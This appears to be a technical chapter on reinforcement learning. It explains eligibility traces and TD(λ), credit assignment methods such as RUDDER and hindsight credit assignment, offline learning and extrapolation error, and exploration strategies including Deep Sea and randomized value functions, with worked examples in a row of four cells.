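An agent can average the n-step returns for all n instead of choosing one n. The usual weights are 1 − λ for the one-step return, (1 − λ)λ for the two-step return, (1 − λ)λ² for the three-step return and so on, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. If the episode ends, the complete return gets all the remaining weight.

Eligibility traces give nearly the same result without waiting for later rewards. The agent keeps a number e(s) for each state, which starts each episode at 0 and records how recently and how often the agent has visited that state. At every step, it shrinks all the traces, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then uses the latest TD error to update every state in proportion to its trace:

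e(s) ← γλe(s), plus 1 if s = Sₜ

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s)

This method is called TD(λ). With λ = 0, only the current state has a trace, so the method is TD(0). With λ = 1, it closely matches Monte Carlo. At λ = 0.8, traces in the row of cells are multiplied by 0.72 at each step. When the agent leaves by the right exit in the first episode, the traces of cells 1 to 4 are 0.373, 0.518, 0.72 and 1, and the TD error of 1 updates the values of all four cells.

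| Method, after one episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.8 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Actor-critic methods need a similar choice for the number that updates the actor. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same weighted average to estimates of the advantage. The result is a discounted sum of TD errors:

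Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the single TD error of the basic actor-critic method. At λ = 1, it is the complete return minus the critic's estimate for the starting state. In the first episode in the row of cells, a single TD error changed the actor only in cell 4. With λ = 0.8, the advantage estimate for the move out of cell 1 is 0.72³ = 0.373, which raises the probability of moving right there from 0.5 to 0.523.

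Schulman and colleagues point out that more samples reduce the harm from variance, but a biased update can lead to a poor policy however many samples the agent collects. They also found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They wanted to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards, so any γ below 1 introduced bias even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. With γ = 0.99, effects that arrive much more than 100 steps after an action have little influence on the update.

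### Why closeness in time is a poor guide to cause

A trace assigns credit by how recently the agent visited a state. This is a reasonable first guess because an action's effects often come soon after it, but the formula doesn't account for whether the action affected the reward.

Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but the first choice alone determines whether it gets the reward. If an episode lasts 21 steps and γλ is 0.72, the first action has a trace of 0.72²⁰ ≈ 0.001 when the reward arrives, while the last action, which had no effect on the reward, has a trace of 1.

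Schulman and colleagues measure the effect of an action by the difference between two expected rewards. The first is the expected reward l steps after the agent takes action a in state s, and the second is the expected reward l steps after it chooses by its usual policy in that state. The true advantage is the discounted sum of these differences over all delays l. In the example, the difference for the first action is 0 at every delay except the last, and for later actions it is 0 at every delay.

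TD(λ) can still find the correct values if it stores them in a table and gets enough varied experience. The irrelevant last action sometimes occurs in episodes without a reward, and its alternative sometimes occurs in episodes with one, so their estimates come to match. When experience is varied enough, time-based credit therefore mostly affects how much of it the agent needs.

### An idle action that always comes first

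Suppose the designer adds a starting state before cell 1, where the agent can ring a bell or stay silent. Both actions give a reward of 0 and lead to cell 1, so the bell has no effect. In the first episode, the agent happens to ring the bell, then moves right four times and gets the reward of 1.

With traces, every action on this trajectory gains value, including ringing the bell. If the agent then always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will repeat the same trajectory. Its estimate for moving right from cell 1 will approach 0.729, and its estimate for ringing will approach 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. The estimates for moving left and staying silent will stay at 0.

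The bell's value of 0.656 is correct, since an agent that rings it and then walks right does have that expected return. The mistake is in the comparison with silence, which is also worth 0.656. These episodes alone don't show that moving right is necessary and ringing the bell is not, because the agent has always done both.

The agent can tell the decisions apart by leaving each one out. When it moves left from cell 1, it gets a reward of 0.1. When it stays silent, it arrives in cell 1 as usual, and Q-learning's target is 0.656. The estimate for silence rises to 0.328 after one try and to 0.636 after five. Monte Carlo might need more tries. If the agent stays silent and then explores by leaving through the left exit, the return from the start is only 0.09, and Monte Carlo includes that low return in its estimate for silence. Q-learning instead uses the value of cell 1 learned from other episodes.

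So credit assignment depends on exploration, even in an actor-critic method. Once the agent always rings the bell, the critic's value estimate at the start converges to 0.656 and the TD errors fall to 0, so the bell gets no further credit but keeps what it got earlier. If ringing carried a penalty of 0.1, it would be worth 0.556 and silence would still be worth 0.656, but an agent that never tried silence would keep ringing.

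### RUDDER moves the reward to an earlier step

In 2018 and 2019, two groups proposed methods for identifying the relevant decisions more directly. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) keeps an episode's total reward the same but distributes it differently across steps. It trains a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps, to predict the episode's total reward after each step. The redistributed reward for a step is the change in that prediction.

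For example, suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent picked up a key at step 3 and 0 otherwise, and the agent picks up the key in half of the episodes. A perfect predictor would output 0.5 until step 3, then 1 if the agent took the key and 0 if it didn't. Taking the key therefore gets a redistributed reward of +0.5, leaving it gets −0.5, and every later step gets 0. These rewards and the initial prediction of 0.5 add up to the original total. If the network's predictions are imperfect, RUDDER adds a correction at the end of the episode to preserve that total.

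Redistributing the reward leaves the total unchanged, so the best policies also stay the same. With an ideal redistribution, the expected sum of future rewards after any action is 0. The agent can therefore compare the actions in a state by averaging their immediate redistributed rewards, without passing credit back through a chain of value estimates.

One of the paper's experiments, Trace-Back, uses a 15-by-15 grid. If the agent moves up and then right on its first two steps, it receives −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode, for a total of 100. Any other start gives it 50 immediately and nothing later. From the third step on, the environment moves the agent at random, regardless of its actions. The table shows the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the running average of the return exceeded 90. Q(λ) and Sarsa(λ) are Q-learning and Sarsa with eligibility traces,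 with λ = 0.9.

| Method | Reward after 6 steps | Reward after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,049 to 1,159 |
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 186,874 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 8,682 | 273,061 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential in the delay, but in these figures it grows more slowly. From the first column to the second, the delay increases by a factor of 3.3 and Q(λ)'s learning time by a factor of 12.7, which is closer to growth with the square of the delay.

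The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo, which can solve this task very fast, according to the paper's appendix. In another artificial task, with a delay of 20, Monte Carlo needed about 22,900 episodes and RUDDER about 3,800. RUDDER's results on Atari games were more modest. Its final scores were higher than those of the same learning algorithm without RUDDER in 29 of 52 games, and lower in 23.

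RUDDER finds the steps that predict the reward, which may not be the steps that cause it. Suppose the agent always rings a bell just before picking up the key, and never rings it otherwise. The prediction then jumps at the bell, so the bell gets the +0.5 and the key gets 0. Episodes with only the bell or only the key would correct this. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution can produce spurious rewards, and that their network has problems with very long sequences.

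The network also needs episodes with different outcomes to learn from. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) implements RUDDER with a 16-unit network and starts training the predictor only after the agent has collected more than 256 episodes and seen at least two different returns.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. They train a model to estimate h(a | s, s′), the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. They then divide this by π(a | s), the probability that the policy takes the action anyway. By Bayes' rule, the ratio shows how much the action changed the chance of reaching s′:

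h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(reach s′ after taking a in s) / P(reach s′ from s)

A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. In the row of cells, a coin-tossing agent that starts in cell 3 leaves by the right exit with probability 0.6. The probability is 0.8 if its first move is right and 0.4 if it is left, so the ratios are 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

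The action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the average of all later discounted rewards, each multiplied by the ratio for the state where that reward arrived. One trajectory can therefore update the estimates for several actions. If the agent moves left from cell 3 and later reaches the right exit, the reward of 1 still counts as 1.33 in the estimate for moving right.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a task called Delayed Effect. The agent's first choice determines whether the final state gives a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same after either choice. In results averaged over 100 runs, an actor-critic method with three-step returns failed to learn good estimates because it bootstrapped from states that looked identical. Monte Carlo returns solved that problem but performed worse when the researchers added random rewards with a standard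 deviation of 2 to the states in between. The hindsight method based on future states handled this noise best, since it could learn that the first choice had no effect on those rewards. A version based on the total return did about as well as the standard method, because the noise was part of the return.

In another task, every state in a chain had a shortcut to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, standard estimates of the shortcut's advantage were still poor after 1,000 trajectories, while the hindsight estimates were more accurate.

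The method still can't identify an idle action without exploration. If the agent always rings the bell, both h and π are 1, so the ratio is 1 whether the bell is idle or essential. If the policy never takes an action, π is 0 and the ratio is undefined, so the theorem excludes such actions. Hindsight makes better use of rare actions, but the agent has to take them sometimes.

### What has followed

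Work from 2026 mostly keeps these two ideas but changes how the agent estimates the quantities. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) redistributes reward with a graph of explanations instead of a return predictor. An event that explains the reward may have its own explanation, so credit can pass back through several events. As in RUDDER, redistribution doesn't change the total reward.

Several recent methods apply hindsight to language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns. To estimate h, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the final outcome to the agent's prompt and has the same language model estimate how likely each earlier action was. This avoids training a separate model, but the credit is only as good as the model's judgment of its own actions. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that the ratio recovers the action values only if the probabilities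 are exact and the policy gives the relevant actions nonzero probability. Crediting individual tokens is harder still. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) explains that accurate hindsight probabilities for tokens would require alternative continuations from the same point or an additional model.

Other methods estimate what would have happened without an action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes one called C3, which replaces a single turn with a default and credits the turn with the difference in reward. This is the same test as leaving out the bell, except that the reward without the turn may be an estimate. The survey recommends checking such estimates by restoring the environment to its earlier state and trying the alternative, unless there is good reason to assume the recorded data are enough.

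## What does an agent learn about actions it never tries?

The agent that always rang the bell never learned the value of not ringing it. Similarly, an agent can miss its largest reward if it never tries the action that leads to it.

A purely greedy Q-learning agent in the row of four cells starts with all its estimates at 0, so its first choice is a tie. If it moves left from cell 1, it leaves with a reward of 0.1, and with a step size of 0.5 its estimate for moving left rises to 0.05. The estimate for moving right is still 0, so the agent moves left in every later episode. The estimate for left rises to 0.075, then 0.0875, and reaches 0.0999 after ten episodes, while the estimate for right stays at 0.

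If the reward at the right exit is raised from 1 to 1,000, the true optimal value of moving right from cell 1 rises from 0.729 to 729, but the agent's choices and estimates stay the same. They would also stay the same if the right exit paid −1,000.

If the agent breaks every tie by tossing a coin, it will almost always settle on the left exit. In the first episode it wanders at random, and its chance of reaching the right exit before the left one is 1 in 5. If it succeeds, it will go right whenever it reaches cell 4, so in the second episode it only has to reach that cell, with a chance of 1 in 4. In the third episode it has to reach cell 3 (1 in 3), and in the fourth, cell 2 (1 in 2). If it leaves by the left exit in any of these episodes, it will go left forever. The chance of settling on the right exit is therefore 1 in 120. Raising the reward to 1,000 would not change this, because the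 agent's choices depend only on which estimates are above 0.

### Why an unsampled reward changes nothing

Each Q-learning update changes only the table entry for the action the agent just took, so rewards that would follow untried actions never affect its estimates. If two environments differ only in what follows actions the agent never takes, the agent collects the same data in both and learns the same estimates.

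*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) makes the same point precisely with a card game. The game has one card for each step of experience, stacked in order above a bottom card that holds the initial estimates. To value an action in a state, a player goes down the stack from the top until a card matches both. With probability α, the step size, the player accepts that card, collects its reward and continues from its next state using only the cards below. Otherwise, the player keeps looking. Reaching the bottom card ends the game and pays the initial estimate.

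Watkins and Dayan prove that Q-learning's estimates are the optimal values of this game. After two moves left in the row of cells, the search has a 75% chance of accepting one of the two cards that pay 0.1 and a 25% chance of reaching the bottom card, which pays 0. The value is therefore 0.075, the same as the estimate above. No card matches a move right from cell 1, so that search always ends at the bottom card.

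More accurate value estimates for the agent's own policy wouldn't change its behavior either, because under that policy a move right from cell 1 is worth only 0.081. A single exploratory step right wouldn't help, because the estimates for cell 2 are also 0, so the target would be 0.9 × 0 = 0.

The lock-in happens because the estimate for the untried action is too low. If the left exit gave a reward of −0.1, the estimate for left would fall to −0.05 after one episode, and the agent would try moving right. While an agent keeps acting, it tends to correct an estimate that is too high, because it takes the action and observes the result, but an estimate that is too low can last forever unless something makes the agent explore.

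### What the convergence theorems require

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning with a table converges to Q* with probability 1 requires bounded rewards and step sizes that satisfy two conditions for every state–action pair:

Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

Here αᵢ is the step size the agent uses the ith time it tries that action in that state, and the sums run over all such tries. The first condition lets the estimate move any distance from its starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. A constant step size of 0.5 does not meet the second condition, although it can still work when the environment has no randomness, as in the row of cells.

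The first condition also requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often, since a finite number of step sizes can't add up to infinity. For the greedy agent, the sum for moving right from cell 1 is 0 because it never tries that move. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this requirement is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker one. The theorem doesn't require the agent's experience to come from one continuous trajectory or a particular policy.

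Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it needs further conditions to converge to Q*. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that it converges under similar step-size conditions if the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and if its policy becomes greedy in the limit. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

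The second requirement matters because exploration can change which action is best. In a three-state example from the same paper, with γ = 0.9, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 if the agent doesn't explore, but 58.6 and 58.8 if it explores half the time. The ranking reverses because the first action leads to a state where an exploratory move greatly reduces the return. Sarsa with that much permanent exploration would learn to prefer the second action.

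Both theorems describe endless training, so they don't establish how many episodes an agent needs or how large its errors will be when training stops. Singh and colleagues show that a policy can satisfy both requirements by taking a random action with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent would take about seven random actions in its first million visits to a state. If it has two actions, about half of those would be the greedy action anyway. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still have starting values in much of its table after a long training run.

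Purely greedy learning sometimes works. Singh and colleagues point out that it produced the best backgammon program of its time, along with strong systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling elevators. In backgammon, the dice probably help by leading to varied positions whatever the program chooses, while the row of cells has no such randomness.

### Evaluating one policy from another's data

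An agent can evaluate a single policy without data about every action. The usual coverage condition is that the policy collecting the data has some chance of taking every action the evaluated policy might take, in every state the evaluated policy might reach.

A finite dataset may not include an action even if the agent had some chance of taking it. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) show that when values are stored in a table, the data give the correct values for a policy under any reward rule if and only if the observed frequencies of next states match the true probabilities for every state–action pair the policy uses. One sample of each pair is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random environment may require infinitely many.

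In the row of cells, evaluating the policy that always moves right takes four samples, one move right from each cell. These can come from four different trajectories, and a coin-tossing agent will eventually collect them all. The greedy agent only moves left from cell 1, so its data are enough to evaluate only the policy of leaving immediately.

Reweighting samples doesn't help an agent learn about actions missing from its data, because there are no samples of those actions to reweight. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes this point about methods that reweight data to match the agent's current policy.

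Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an imaginary environment. In that environment, the observed frequencies are the true probabilities, and any untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. For the greedy agent, this means that moving right from cell 1 gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so moving left is optimal there.

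### How a neural network values an untried action

In a neural network, training on tried actions also changes the estimates for untried ones, because they share weights.

Fujimoto and colleagues show the danger using an example with two states, X and Y, and two actions, called "press" and "return" here. Pressing in X gives a reward of 1 and leads to Y. Returning from Y gives a reward of 0 and leads to X. Pressing in Y gives a reward of 0. The data contain one press in X and one return from Y, which is optimal behaviour. With γ = 0.9, the press in X has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and the return from Y has a value of 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74.

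The estimator in the example predicts an action's value by averaging over examples of that action, giving more weight to those from similar states. With only one example of each action, it estimates the value of pressing at 5.26 and returning at 4.74 in both states. The agent therefore also presses in Y, where pressing gives no reward.

This estimator's targets use only actions in the data, so its values for the two tried pairs are correct. Q-learning's targets would use the maximum over all actions, including pressing in Y, which is not in the data. If the agent kept one value, x, for pressing in both states, x would have to satisfy x = 1 + 0.9x, which gives 10. The untried pair would then make the estimate for pressing in the other state almost twice its true value.

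Taking the maximum over next actions biases the target upward even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Suppose the next state has four untried actions, each really worth 0.5, and the network's errors are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The average error is 0, but the target uses only the highest estimate, 0.7, so with γ = 0.9 it is too high by 0.18. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same account, in which the maximum selects the overestimate and bootstrapping spreads the error to other estimates. Noisy rewards can cause a similar bias for tried actions, but the agent then has at least some evidence about the action.

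In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset. If it overvalues an action, it can't try that action and correct the estimate, so the error can remain. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" for errors that give unfamiliar actions unrealistic values.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2018 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method in which the actor learns to output the action with the highest value estimate from the critic. One agent collected a million steps of data, and a second learned from those data without acting. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

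| Data | How the first agent collected them | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All its training experience, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | Worse than the first agent, with very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | Its training experience with less noise, while the second agent learned from the same data | Much worse in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
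| Imitation | The behaviour of an already trained expert | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

The concurrent result is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the agents' different initial policies were enough to cause the gap. In the imitation experiment, the data came from an expert, so it contained little evidence about bad actions. The second agent soon learned to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken.

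Data from a worse policy can be more useful if they cover more actions. DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data, then chooses among them by estimated value. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all three experiments and in a fourth with noisy demonstrations. They prove that the table version, in a deterministic environment, finds the best policy that uses only actions in the data. Trained on the greedy agent's data, BCQ would still leave by the left exit.

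### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and tried to separate the possible causes of its result. In their setup, which they call tandem learning, an active agent plays the game and learns from its experience. A passive agent with the same network design but different starting weights learns from the same batches in the same order, and plays only during tests. Both agents use Double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation of action values, and each run has 200 rounds of a million steps.

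The passive agents generally learned poorly from data that were good enough for the active agents. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less closely related for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

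Most of the follow-up tests used four games. In one test, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the same training targets as the active agent. This removed the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only slightly. They conclude that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

In a stricter test, the researchers trained one agent, copied it, and stopped training the original, so both agents started with the same weights. The original kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the resulting data. Although the copy began with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Its performance also collapsed when it trained on complete Monte Carlo returns, without bootstrapping or a maximum in the target. The network predicted the returns in the data accurately but made large errors for rarely tried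 actions. Because the copy picked the action with the highest estimate, a few overestimates were enough to ruin its play.

Changing the training data had a large effect. Passive agents did better relative to active ones when the active agent took more random actions. Making the game itself random, by sometimes repeating the previous action, made no substantial difference, presumably because it added few new actions to the data. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The passive agent's own play helps because it includes the actions that agent overvalues.

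The passive agent's performance also depends on which layers of its network it trains. When it trained only the final, linear layer and took the rest from the active agent, it performed as well as the active agent. More training on the same data made passive agents worse, so the problem wasn't too little training.

Ostrovski and colleagues offer a working conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. The evidence is weaker for very large and varied datasets. Earlier work had reported strong offline results on Atari using all 200 million steps of an agent's training, while the passive agents in the tandem experiments sampled only from the latest million. Larger buffers helped the passive agents, but mostly by delaying their decline.

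### Work since 2025

Recent research mostly accepts this account and examines which untried actions cause problems. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes untried actions that lie between tried ones from those outside their range. The data on either side limit the estimates for actions in between, but outside the range a network may continue an upward trend in estimated value, which makes the most extreme action look best.

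The paper measured this with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Actions in the datasets averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. This remained true with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a similar scale.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the tandem design to agents that learn a model of their environment. It also includes an agent that has the active agent's entire final dataset from the start, which separates the effect of not acting from the effect of seeing the data in a particular order.

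According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods keep the policy close to the data, keep untried actions out of the targets, or deliberately lower the estimates for untried actions. All three help protect the agent from bad actions whose values it overestimates, but they can also stop it from using good actions that are missing from the data. In the row of cells, lowering the estimate for an untried move right would only reinforce the greedy agent's mistake.

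*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to avoid this drawback by penalising only the harmful untried actions, which it identifies partly with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. In a test on 10,000 states, the critic gave higher values to the actions the method classed as beneficial than to those it classed as harmful. These values are the critic's estimates, so the test doesn't show that the actions classed as beneficial would earn higher returns.

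## How do exploration methods find distant rewards?

The greedy agent in the row of four cells keeps collecting 0.1 at the left exit because it never makes the four moves that lead to the reward of 1. An exploration method has to make it take actions other than those it estimates to be best. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) relates its categories to an older division between undirected and directed methods. Undirected methods choose exploratory actions at random, while directed methods use what the agent has learned so far to favour unfamiliar or informative actions.

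### Random actions

The best-known undirected method is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). At each step, with probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it picks at random from all the available actions, including that one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the other action 5% of the time.

Suppose the agent has already used the left exit a few times, so left looks best in cell 1, while every estimate in cells 2 to 4 is still 0. It moves right from cell 1 with probability 0.05 and breaks the ties in the other cells by tossing a coin. The probability of a straight run to the right exit is

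0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625, or 1 in 160.

The odds get worse as the agent learns. If it steps right and then back to cell 1, Q-learning's target for the move left from cell 2 is 0.9 × Q(1, left). That is above 0, so left now looks best in cell 2 as well. Later trips do the same to cells 3 and 4. Once left looks best everywhere, a straight run needs four exploratory moves in a row:

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or 1 in 160,000.

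Counting runs with detours improves this only to about 1 in 138,000.

One success isn't enough for one-step Q-learning either, because it raises only the estimate for the last move. To reach cell 4 again in a straight run, the agent must make three exploratory moves in a row, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. Eligibility traces help by crediting all four moves at once.

A larger ε makes the far exit easier to find. At ε = 1, the agent chooses left or right at random at every step and reaches that exit in one episode out of five. But the randomness reduces reward later. Even at ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned to go right leaves the straight route in about 19% of episodes. Designers therefore often start with ε near 1 and lower it during training, which works if the agent finds the distant reward before ε gets small.

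Boltzmann exploration is a related method that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/η), where the temperature η sets how random the choice is. A slightly worse action gets more tries than a much worse one, but the formula doesn't account for how much evidence the agent has for each estimate. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call both methods "dithering" and point out that a dithering agent keeps sampling actions it already has good reason to consider bad.

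### Optimistic starting values and bonuses

A designer can keep the greedy agent from getting stuck by starting every estimate at or above the highest possible return:

Q₀(s, a) ≥ the largest return the agent could ever get

If no reward exceeds a positive number R_max, a starting value of R_max/(1 − γ) is always high enough. In the row of cells, no return exceeds 1, so a starting value of 1 is enough. For a purely greedy Q-learning agent with a step size of 0.5, the worst case is breaking every tie by moving left. In the first episode, such an agent leaves by the left exit, and its estimate for that move falls from 1 to 0.55. In the second episode, it moves right because its estimate for that move is still 1. In each new cell it tries left first, but the estimate for left drops and it soon heads right again. It reaches the right exit on the tenth move of the second episode.

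Starting values of 0 are already optimistic if every reward is negative, so shifting all rewards by a constant can change how much an agent explores. Little of the starting value remains after a few tries, so this optimism won't make the agent explore again if the environment changes. With a neural network, training on visited states can also lower the estimates for unvisited ones before the agent reaches them. Osband and colleagues note that universally optimistic starting values don't carry over from tables to value functions that generalise.

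Upper confidence bounds add the optimism when the agent chooses. In the version Sutton and Barto give for a single repeated choice, the agent picks the action with the largest value of

Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of choices so far, N(a) is how often the agent has picked action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An untried action counts as the best. Suppose the agent has made 100 choices in cell 1, 99 of them left with an estimate of 0.1 and one right with an estimate of 0. With c = 0.1, left scores 0.122 and right scores 0.215, so the agent moves right. If the estimate for right stays at 0, it does so three times running and then goes back to left until about its 220th choice.

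This bonus affects only the choice in front of the agent. A count-based bonus reaches further because it is part of the reward. The agent learns from

Rₜ₊₁ + β/√n(Sₜ, Aₜ)

where n(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the number of times it has taken that action in that state and β sets the size of the bonus. The update rules pass the bonus back to earlier states like any other reward, so bonuses in cell 4 can eventually draw the agent there from the start. Each time n quadruples, the bonus halves.

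### The Deep Sea problem

Osband and colleagues designed a problem called Deep Sea to show how much this difference matters. A diver starts in the top-left cell of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row at every step, moving either left or right. An episode lasts N steps. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds either treasure, worth +1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal probability. The diver can open it only by moving right at every step, and each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The diver knows all this, but not what the chest holds or which of two buttons means "right", which can vary from cell to cell.

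One wrong move here puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode, whereas in the row of cells an agent could step back and try again. A diver who chooses at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so the expected wait is 2^N episodes. For N = 10 that is 1,024 episodes, and for N = 50 it is about 10¹⁵.

| How the diver explores | Episodes needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | Unlikely ever to learn | The chest is worth 0 on average, and getting there costs something |
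| Seeks only immediate information | Unlikely ever to learn | Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, another move right there costs something and teaches it nothing at that step |
| Adds random actions | About 2^N | It must move right N times in a row by chance |
| Assumes the best case | At most N | It heads for the supposed treasure and learns the buttons in at least one more cell per episode |
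| Draws a random guess for each episode | About 2N at most | In half of the episodes it guesses treasure and heads for the chest |

The diver that seeks immediate information explores deliberately but still fails. Moving right from the first cell is useful because of what the diver can learn many steps later, and a method that looks one step ahead doesn't take that into account. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for methods that account for this later information.

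### Randomised value functions

Assuming the best case works in Deep Sea, but in large problems it is hard to compute what the best case is. Osband and colleagues therefore extend the random guess. Before each episode their agent adds fresh noise to every reward in its stored data and refits its value function to the altered data. It then acts greedily on the result until the episode ends. In a table, the fitted value of an action is roughly the average, over the n times the agent has tried it, of

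r + z + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward and z is the noise, drawn with mean 0 and variance v. Averaging cancels most of the noise for an action with many tries and little of it for an action with few. The method also pulls each value towards a random starting guess with variance λ, so the noise added to an action's value has variance

v/(n + v/λ).

With v = λ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 for an untried action and 0.1 after 99 tries. If the greedy agent in the row of cells had taken the left exit 99 times and never moved right, its random value for moving right would exceed its random value for moving left in about 46% of episodes. That percentage would fall as the agent collected more data.

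The noise also has to affect the values of earlier cells. The refit computes the value of cell 3 from the noisy values of cell 4, so a rarely tried action in cell 4 also makes the values of cells 3, 2 and 1 uncertain. In some episodes the whole route to the right then looks good, and the agent follows it to the end. The agent must keep one random value function for the entire episode, because drawing a new one at every step would often make it change direction halfway.

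In Deep Sea, Osband and colleagues measured how many episodes passed before the agent's average shortfall from the best possible return fell to 0.5. When the agent computed values from a set of features, the number of episodes grew roughly with N², but the problem was easier because they had built the features so that some combination of them gave the true values exactly. For a plain table, their proved bound suggests growth with N⁵, and the measured times were largely consistent with this. At N = 50, N⁵ is still far less than 2^N. In a version with noisy rewards, the agent sometimes settled too early and never opened the chest if v was smaller than the noise in the rewards, and it learned slowly if v was too large.

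Refitting everything before each episode takes too much computation for large neural networks, so the practical version trains several networks in parallel, each on differently resampled data. With N = 25, using more than about 20 networks brought little further benefit. Osband and colleagues also tried this version on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The agent receives a small penalty for each push and a reward only when the pole is upright and steady near the middle. A deep Q-learning agent with ε-greedy exploration learned to keep still, while an agent with 20 randomised networks of the same design learned to swing the pole up.

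### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have long used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration. The player has to find keys, open doors and avoid traps in a level of 24 rooms. According to Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, and a wrong one is often fatal. In their comparison, three standard deep Q-learning agents (DQN, Rainbow and IQN) all had a median score of 0 after 200 million frames. The average human score is 4,753.

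Counting visits doesn't work well here because the agent sees screen images, and few images repeat exactly. Researchers instead compute an intrinsic reward from some other measure of novelty. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The agent trains the second to reproduce the first one's output f(s) on the images it sees, and the bonus is the squared error of the second network's prediction f̂(s):

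bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for images like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works as a rough substitute for a count.

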